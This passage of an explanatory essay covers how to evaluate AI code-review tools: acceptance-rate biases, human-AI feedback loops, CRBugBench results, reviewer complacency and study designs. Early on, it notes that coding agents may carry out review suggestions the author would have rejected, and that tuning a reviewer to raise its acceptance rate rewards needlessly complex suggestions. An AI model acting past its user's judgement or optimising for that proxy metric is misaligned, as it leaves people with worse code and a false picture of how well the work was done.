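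People who lose trust and stop using a tool can have a similar effect because they are no longer counted in the data. ByteDance's Outdated Rate counts only comments that someone has seen, and Uber's 75% comes from engineers who interact with the tool, so a developer who never opens the comments lowers neither figure. About 62% of BitsAI-CR's users were still using it in their second week and about 48% after eight weeks. If the most sceptical people left, the remaining users would accept a larger share of comments even if the comments were no better.

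Coding agents make acceptance even harder to interpret. When an author passes every comment to her agent, the agent may carry out suggestions that she would have rejected, and the platform records them as addressed. Bond and Ketkar say that accuracy matters more when agents read the reviews. A team that tunes its AI reviewer on an agent's edits is learning how the agent responds to comments, and a person may not have judged those comments.

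An accepted suggestion may not improve the code either. Zhong and colleagues measured the code before and after 3,382 adopted suggestions. Those from AI agents added about twice as many statements as those from people (0.22 compared with 0.11 on average) and more branching logic. These increases are small, and some of the added code may be a necessary check for errors. But adopting a suggestion raises the acceptance rate even if it makes the code needlessly complicated, so tuning a tool to raise that rate would encourage more such suggestions.

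### Feedback loops in experiments and in code review

Experiments on other tasks have shown that people and AI systems can amplify each other's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad. They had a slight bias, answering "more sad" about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers said "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the system's judgements then became more biased.

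People's bias grew more when they saw the AI's judgements than when they saw other people's. This was partly because the AI had exaggerated the original bias and partly because people responded differently to answers they believed came from an AI. Participants often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them. In another of the experiments, an accurate AI made people's judgements more accurate.

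A similar process might occur in code review if reviewers slightly prefer style comments. A tool trained on their reactions could then post mostly style comments, and new reviewers could learn from it that review is about style. But the experiments can't show how strong this effect would be. Judging faces takes seconds, and participants had no tests to run or colleagues to ask. The AI also learned from one group and influenced another, so the researchers didn't follow the same people through repeated versions of the tool.

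Studies of code review measure parts of the feedback loop between people and AI tools. Google randomly gave AutoCommenter to about half its developers in July 2023. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many exchanges authors and reviewers had, though developers coded slightly faster. This is good evidence about the effect of having the tool, but the experiment would have to follow both groups through several revisions of the tool to show how people and the tool change each other. ByteDance did track developers' responses through weeks of revisions, but without a comparison group it can't tell whether any change in those responses came from the developers or from the comments they saw.

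*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) links the original human discussion to the rule that a system extracts from it, the later AI comment that applies the rule, and what developers do about that comment. It also checks each rule against what the reviewers originally wrote, because an accepted comment doesn't show that the rule kept their meaning. For example, the shop's reviewer might write that the discount function mustn't return null because the invoice module subtracts its result. A system could turn this into "functions should not return null". Comments based on that rule might have a high acceptance rate, even though the rule leaves out what the reviewer knew about invoices.

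That trace covers how a reviewer's knowledge changes the tool and how developers respond. Measuring the full loop would also require following the reviewer, who might stop mentioning null values once the tool flags them, and might eventually stop checking the invoices.

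## Why tests of prompts and single outputs miss these changes

Engineers who maintain an AI reviewer have to decide whether a new model or a rewritten prompt improves it. The quickest way is to run the old and new versions on the same code changes and score the comments. No reviewer acts on the comments in this test, so the scores can't show whether people search less, approve sooner or learn less after months with the tool.

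### How a review benchmark works

A review benchmark is a fixed set of past code changes with known problems. The AI reviewer comments on each change, and testers score the comments by whether they identify the known problem. For the discount change, that would be the invoice bug, so three correct comments about tests and names would score nothing.

Many benchmarks score AI reviews against human reviewers' comments. Early ones measured how much the wording of the two overlapped. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a newer one, c-CRAB, that turns each human comment into a test and checks whether a coding agent can pass it by following the AI's review. With both methods, an AI reviewer gets no credit for a valid point that no human reviewer made.

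The same paper, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, introduced CRBugBench in 2026, a benchmark that uses confirmed bugs instead. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug got past review and someone fixed it later. The researchers traced these later-fixed bugs to the pull request that had last edited the faulty lines. They used language models to filter out doubtful cases, then checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

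In each task, an agent gets the change, its description and a copy of the project from that time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search the project and run code, and it lists its findings with the most severe first. Three language models then vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The main measure is:

recall@k = tasks where one of the first k findings identifies the bug ÷ all tasks

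Claude Opus 5 did best of the ten models tested.

| Findings counted | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that got past review |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

Its average for the first five findings was 71.9%, at $2.97 and about ten minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, reached 47.7%. Agents did much worse on the private code, where scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible from the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. The invoice bug is also one that reviewers can't see from the changed lines.

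These are shares of the bugs that somebody eventually found, so they leave out defects nobody has noticed. Recall also doesn't directly penalise wrong comments. Claude Opus 5 averaged about six findings per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matches the known bug.

### What the score leaves out about the reviewer

Suppose the code contains 100 defects, of which the AI reviewer finds 40. The person finds half of the other 60, so together they find 70. In general:

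share found together = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the share of defects the AI finds, and h is the share of the remaining defects that the person finds. A benchmark measures a. If the person gradually stops searching beyond the AI's comments, h falls, but the benchmark score stays the same.

| Situation | AI finds (a) | Person finds of the rest (h) | Found together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person searches fully | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
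| Person searches little | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Better AI, person searches little | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

If the same person finds half of all defects when working alone, 0.46 is worse than having no AI reviewer. With a = 0.40, this happens whenever h is below about 0.17. In the last row, the team has upgraded to a tool with a 50% higher benchmark score, yet the team finds fewer defects than it did with the weaker tool and a reviewer who searched fully.

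The formula assumes that the person acts on every correct AI comment, that wrong comments do no harm, and that all defects matter equally. If the person dismisses a quarter of the correct comments and those defects go unfixed, the total in the first row falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the person searches just as hard.

A low h also doesn't prove that someone has stopped searching, because the defects an AI misses may be harder for people too. CRBugBench gives some evidence of this. People had caught half of its open-source bugs, by design, but only about 36% of the ones Claude Opus 5 missed, which made up 28% of the total. A researcher who saw h fall from 0.50 to 0.36 after a team adopted this tool couldn't conclude that anyone was searching less. The researcher would need to compare h with the share of the same defects that similar people find without AI.

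CRBugBench reports that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure combines the agent's finds with those of people who had reviewed the code separately, so it assumes that people would search just as well with the agent's comments in front of them. If people stopped searching, the total would fall to the agent's own 71.9%.

That is still well above 50%, which is a serious argument against worrying too much about reviewers' habits. Once an AI finds more defects than a person does, the formula can't give a total below what the person finds alone. But the 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't estimate how many defects reviewers normally catch. People in the study were also relatively better than agents at catching maintainability problems, so a team that relied on the agent alone might miss more of those. And the person's own search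 matters more on private code, where agents score lower.

### How a prompt test can favour the wrong prompt

The CRBugBench researchers also tested a prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings. With Claude Opus 4.8, it raised average recall in the first five findings from 58.3% to 64.1% and the average number of findings per review from 2.8 to 4.7. Judged by recall, the longer reviews are the better choice.

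Whether that is right depends on how reviewers respond to two more comments per change. Suppose they find 40% of the remaining defects when reviews are short. The total with the original prompt is then 0.583 + 0.417 × 0.40, or about 75%. With the longer reviews, the team finds fewer defects than before if reviewers find less than about 30% of the remaining defects. Nobody has measured whether their share would fall that far, and a prompt test could do so only if it included human reviewers. ByteDance's experience with developers who ignore long lists of comments makes it a reasonable concern.

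### Experience, workload and teaching

A benchmark scores each task separately, so a correct AI warning about the invoice module gets the same credit whether the reader has just seen 20 useful warnings or 20 false alarms. At work, that experience may determine whether the reader checks the module at all.

A score per change also leaves out how many changes a person has to read. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day and receives four changes, which gives him 15 minutes for each. When his colleagues start using coding agents, he receives eight and has 7.5 minutes for each. If the tool finds 40% of defects, and he finds 50% of the defects it missed in 15 minutes but only 30% in half that time, the share they find together falls from 70% to 58%, even though he hasn't lost any skill or come to trust the tool more.

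After a tool has been tested, teams switch models, rewrite instructions and block rules that developers dislike. The CRBugBench researchers used only one version of the agent software for their main comparison. Even a better model can miss bugs that the older one caught, and the researchers found such regressions, of 8.9%, in some upgrades. A reviewer who had learned to leave certain bugs to the tool might not notice that it no longer finds them.

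Benchmarks also can't measure whether a review comment teaches the author anything. A comment that identifies the invoice bug scores a point even if the author passes it to her agent without reading it. If a colleague instead asks what else uses the discount function, the question might score nothing because it doesn't name the bug, but it could lead the author to find the bug herself and check for similar ones next time.

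### Changes that developers may not notice

People may not notice gradual changes in their own habits, so asking reviewers about them may be less reliable than observing them for months, though it is quicker. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of activity logs with a survey of 62 developers who used AI tools. JetBrains, which makes code editors, supplied anonymous logs from 800 developers' devices, covering October 2022 to October 2024. The company's AI assistant was used every month from April 2024 on 400 of the devices and never on the other 400.

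The table shows the average monthly change in how often developers did three things, next to what survey respondents said about AI's effect on similar habits.

| Action in the logs | AI users | Non-users | Survey: increased | Survey: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or undoing | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Pasting from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Returning to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% | 53.2% |

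Respondents were much more certain about productivity, which 82.3% said had increased. The amount AI users typed also grew far faster than the amount non-users typed.

Small monthly changes are easy to miss. If the number of times someone switches windows each month rises by 6.4 every month, by the end of two years they switch about 147 more times a month, or roughly seven more per working day. Few people would notice that unless they counted. A reviewer who opened slightly fewer related files each month might not notice either.

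The survey respondents were not the people in the logs, though, so the study can't show that any individual was wrong about their own habits. Only 62 of 1,231 invited developers gave usable answers. The 400 "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or another company's assistant, and the AI users were generally more active to begin with. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI caused the differences between the groups. The logs covered work in the editor and didn't directly measure how people review.

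An early 2025 experiment by METR, a research nonprofit, gives a clearer example of people misjudging AI's effect on their work. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026). According to Fortune, the 16 developers had expected AI to speed them up. They were programming rather than reviewing, but reviewers who judge their own thoroughness could make similar mistakes.

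### Studies that could detect a change in habits

A company introducing an AI reviewer could randomly decide which teams get it first. For example, it could divide 12 teams into four groups that start in January, April, July and October. Researchers could then compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it. If detection falls from 50% to 42% in the January group and from 50% to 48% in the waiting groups over the same period, the estimated effect is a drop of 6 percentage points. This comparison separates the effect of experience with the tool from the effect of changes in the code, which the GitHub data on agents' pull requests couldn't do well.

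Staggered adoption requires little beyond making some teams wait, but once the last group starts using the tool in October, no waiting teams are left for comparison. Researchers might then compare the last group with the earlier ones, whose habits are still changing. Suppose detection falls by 3 points in the October group because of the tool and by 2 points in the earlier groups as complacency grows. The comparison would show a loss of only 1 point. With three teams per group, one reorganisation could also distort the result. The waiting teams might also start using other AI tools on their own.

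Any such study needs a measure of how well people review, and approvals and comment counts aren't good enough. Seeded defects are better because the researcher knows what there was to find. If the AI reviewer misses the planted defects, the share that people find is a direct estimate of h for defects of that kind. The main cost is the number required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many in each period:

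n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50% to 10% in the share of defects that reviewers catch takes about 17 planted defects per period, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385. If 20 reviewers each get one planted defect a month, collecting 385 takes more than 19 months. Planting defects more often would shorten that time, but reviewers might notice and search harder than usual.

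Planted defects also have to resemble real ones, and someone has to keep them from reaching users. A team could avoid that risk by giving reviewers old changes with known bugs in a practice copy of the project. The CRBugBench paper recommends that teams build such sets from their own history to test AI reviewers, and the same sets could test people. Reviewers who remembered the original bugs would have to skip those tasks.

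Researchers have to test people without the tool to find out whether they have lost an ability or just use it less. A team could switch off its AI reviewer for one week each quarter and plant defects that week. The team would lose the AI's findings, and the comparison would be unfair if people postponed their hardest reviews until the tool came back. Reviewers would also get practice during the week, so repeated tests might slow the decline they are meant to measure.

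People may also refuse to work without AI, as METR found when it tried to update its experiment. Starting in August 2025, it studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again choosing at random the tasks on which they could use AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

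METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so AI doesn't explain all of the reluctance. The results suggest that AI made the returning developers about 18% faster and the new ones about 4% faster, but neither estimate rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were likely those where AI helped most.

In a study of reviewers, the same problem could hide a loss of skill. Suppose 20 reviewers each find 12 of 20 planted defects before their team adopts AI. A year later, in a test without AI, the ten who rely on it most find 6 each, and the other ten still find 12. The average has fallen from 12 to 9. If five of the ten heavy users refuse the second test, the remaining 15 average 10, and the loss looks like 2 instead of 3. Testing people before they adopt the tool would at least show whether those who later refuse were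 typical at the start.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. A short session with fixed tasks could test what reviewers can do without AI, but not how they behave in their everyday work.

The most informative test would be a long-term comparison in which some teams use the AI reviewer for a year or more while others, chosen at random, work without it. Researchers could follow both groups' detection rates, learning and workload. Few companies are likely to agree to this, because the second group would have to forgo any benefits the tool brings. METR notes that assigning whole people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI makes it harder to recruit developers who don't want to give up AI. It also makes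 the effect harder to detect. The tool would probably change several times during the study, so the results would cover several versions of it.

Some questions can be studied without asking anyone to give up AI. A company could randomly assign some teams to see the AI's comments immediately and others to see them only after submitting their own. After a year, it could use planted defects to test whether the order had affected how widely people search. Such a study might be easier to recruit for, but it couldn't show how either group would have done without AI.

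### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers want AI evaluations to routinely include people. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They argue that testing AI without people steers development towards replacing them, and that joint tests can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness.

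*AI should not be an imitation game*, a project page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, expresses the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's budget of tokens (units of text) or computing power and L is minutes of human time. For code review, f(K, 0) is what the AI finds alone, f(0, L) is what the person finds alone, and f(K, L) is what they find together. A team could also measure how many more defects it finds for each extra minute of human reading. If ten more minutes of reading alongside the AI turn up almost no additional defects, the reviewer may be spending them checking the AI's comments.

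The formula has no term for how long the person has used the tool. A single centaur evaluation would measure the team only on that day, so it would have to be repeated with the same people to show a habit forming. According to the project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations are still in preparation.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on harms that develop through repeated use, including overreliance. Many of its examples concern AI companions and manipulation, but its argument that individually harmless responses can form a harmful pattern fits code review well. For instance, an AI reviewer's comments about style may all be correct, but hundreds of them might teach a human reviewer to look mainly at style.

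Adding people to a test isn't enough if they only rate single answers. Ibrahim and colleagues would still call that a static evaluation, because it doesn't measure a longer exchange or the effect on the user over time. They recommend setting out the steps by which a property of the tool could affect people, then measuring those steps. In code review, a researcher might suspect that many comments on the changed lines lead reviewers to open fewer other files and so miss defects in them. The researcher could vary the number of comments, log which files people open, and count the planted defects they find. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most current platforms for such studies support only single sessions.

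*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) outlines a test for software development that compares four ways of working on real GitHub issues, with a person alone, an AI alone, both working at the same time, or both taking turns. The researchers would record the results, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session, to see whether working with it had improved their skills. A version for code review would use pull requests instead of issues, and would need to repeat the unaided test over months to detect deskilling.

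When AI advises and a person decides, Kulveit and colleagues would prioritise measuring whether people rely on the advice appropriately and override it well. This fits a reviewer working beside an AI reviewer. When AI does the work and a person supervises, they would prioritise measuring how many errors people catch and whether they stay attentive. This fits a reviewer checking AI-authored code.

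Results from people are noisier than results from a fixed set of tasks. Participants differ in programming ability and in how well they work with AI, so one model could beat another because it was paired with stronger participants. Having each person work under several conditions reduces this problem. Some researchers hope to use simulated users instead of people for early tests, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive biases. Both are central to complacency, so a simulated reviewer without them would be a poor substitute for a person here.

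### Why benchmarks are still useful

Joint tests are also expensive. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing a new model with human engineers would cost roughly $10,000, or about $200 per task, using about 50 fresh tasks every few months. Running Claude Opus 5 on all 1,000 open-source tasks in CRBugBench costs about $3,000, or about $3 per task, though the two tests measure different things.

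The difference in speed may matter even more. The best score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between the February and July models. A year-long study of people that began in February would have been less than half finished by July, so a team choosing a tool now can't wait for one. Anyone can also rerun the same tasks on each new model. Agents' answers vary between runs, but it is still much easier to tell whether a tool has improved than it would be with new people and new code each time.

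Benchmarks can also help reviewers decide when to trust a tool. In CRBugBench, agents were less likely to find bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of files, and in pull requests meant to fix other bugs. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. So if an agent lists the invoice module among the files it read and reports no problem, that is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the pull request's description. A reviewer who knows this has good reason to check the author's claims against the code himself.

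Kulveit and colleagues still propose using benchmarks to screen models, along with simulated users to try out ways of working together and real participants mainly when a system is close to deployment. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an expensive human study can lead to a cheaper test. If experiments showed that reviewers search less when a tool posts more than five comments, a benchmark could penalise longer reviews without involving any people. But reviewers who have used the tool for a year may respond differently from those in the original experiment, so researchers would have to check periodically that the penalty still made sense.
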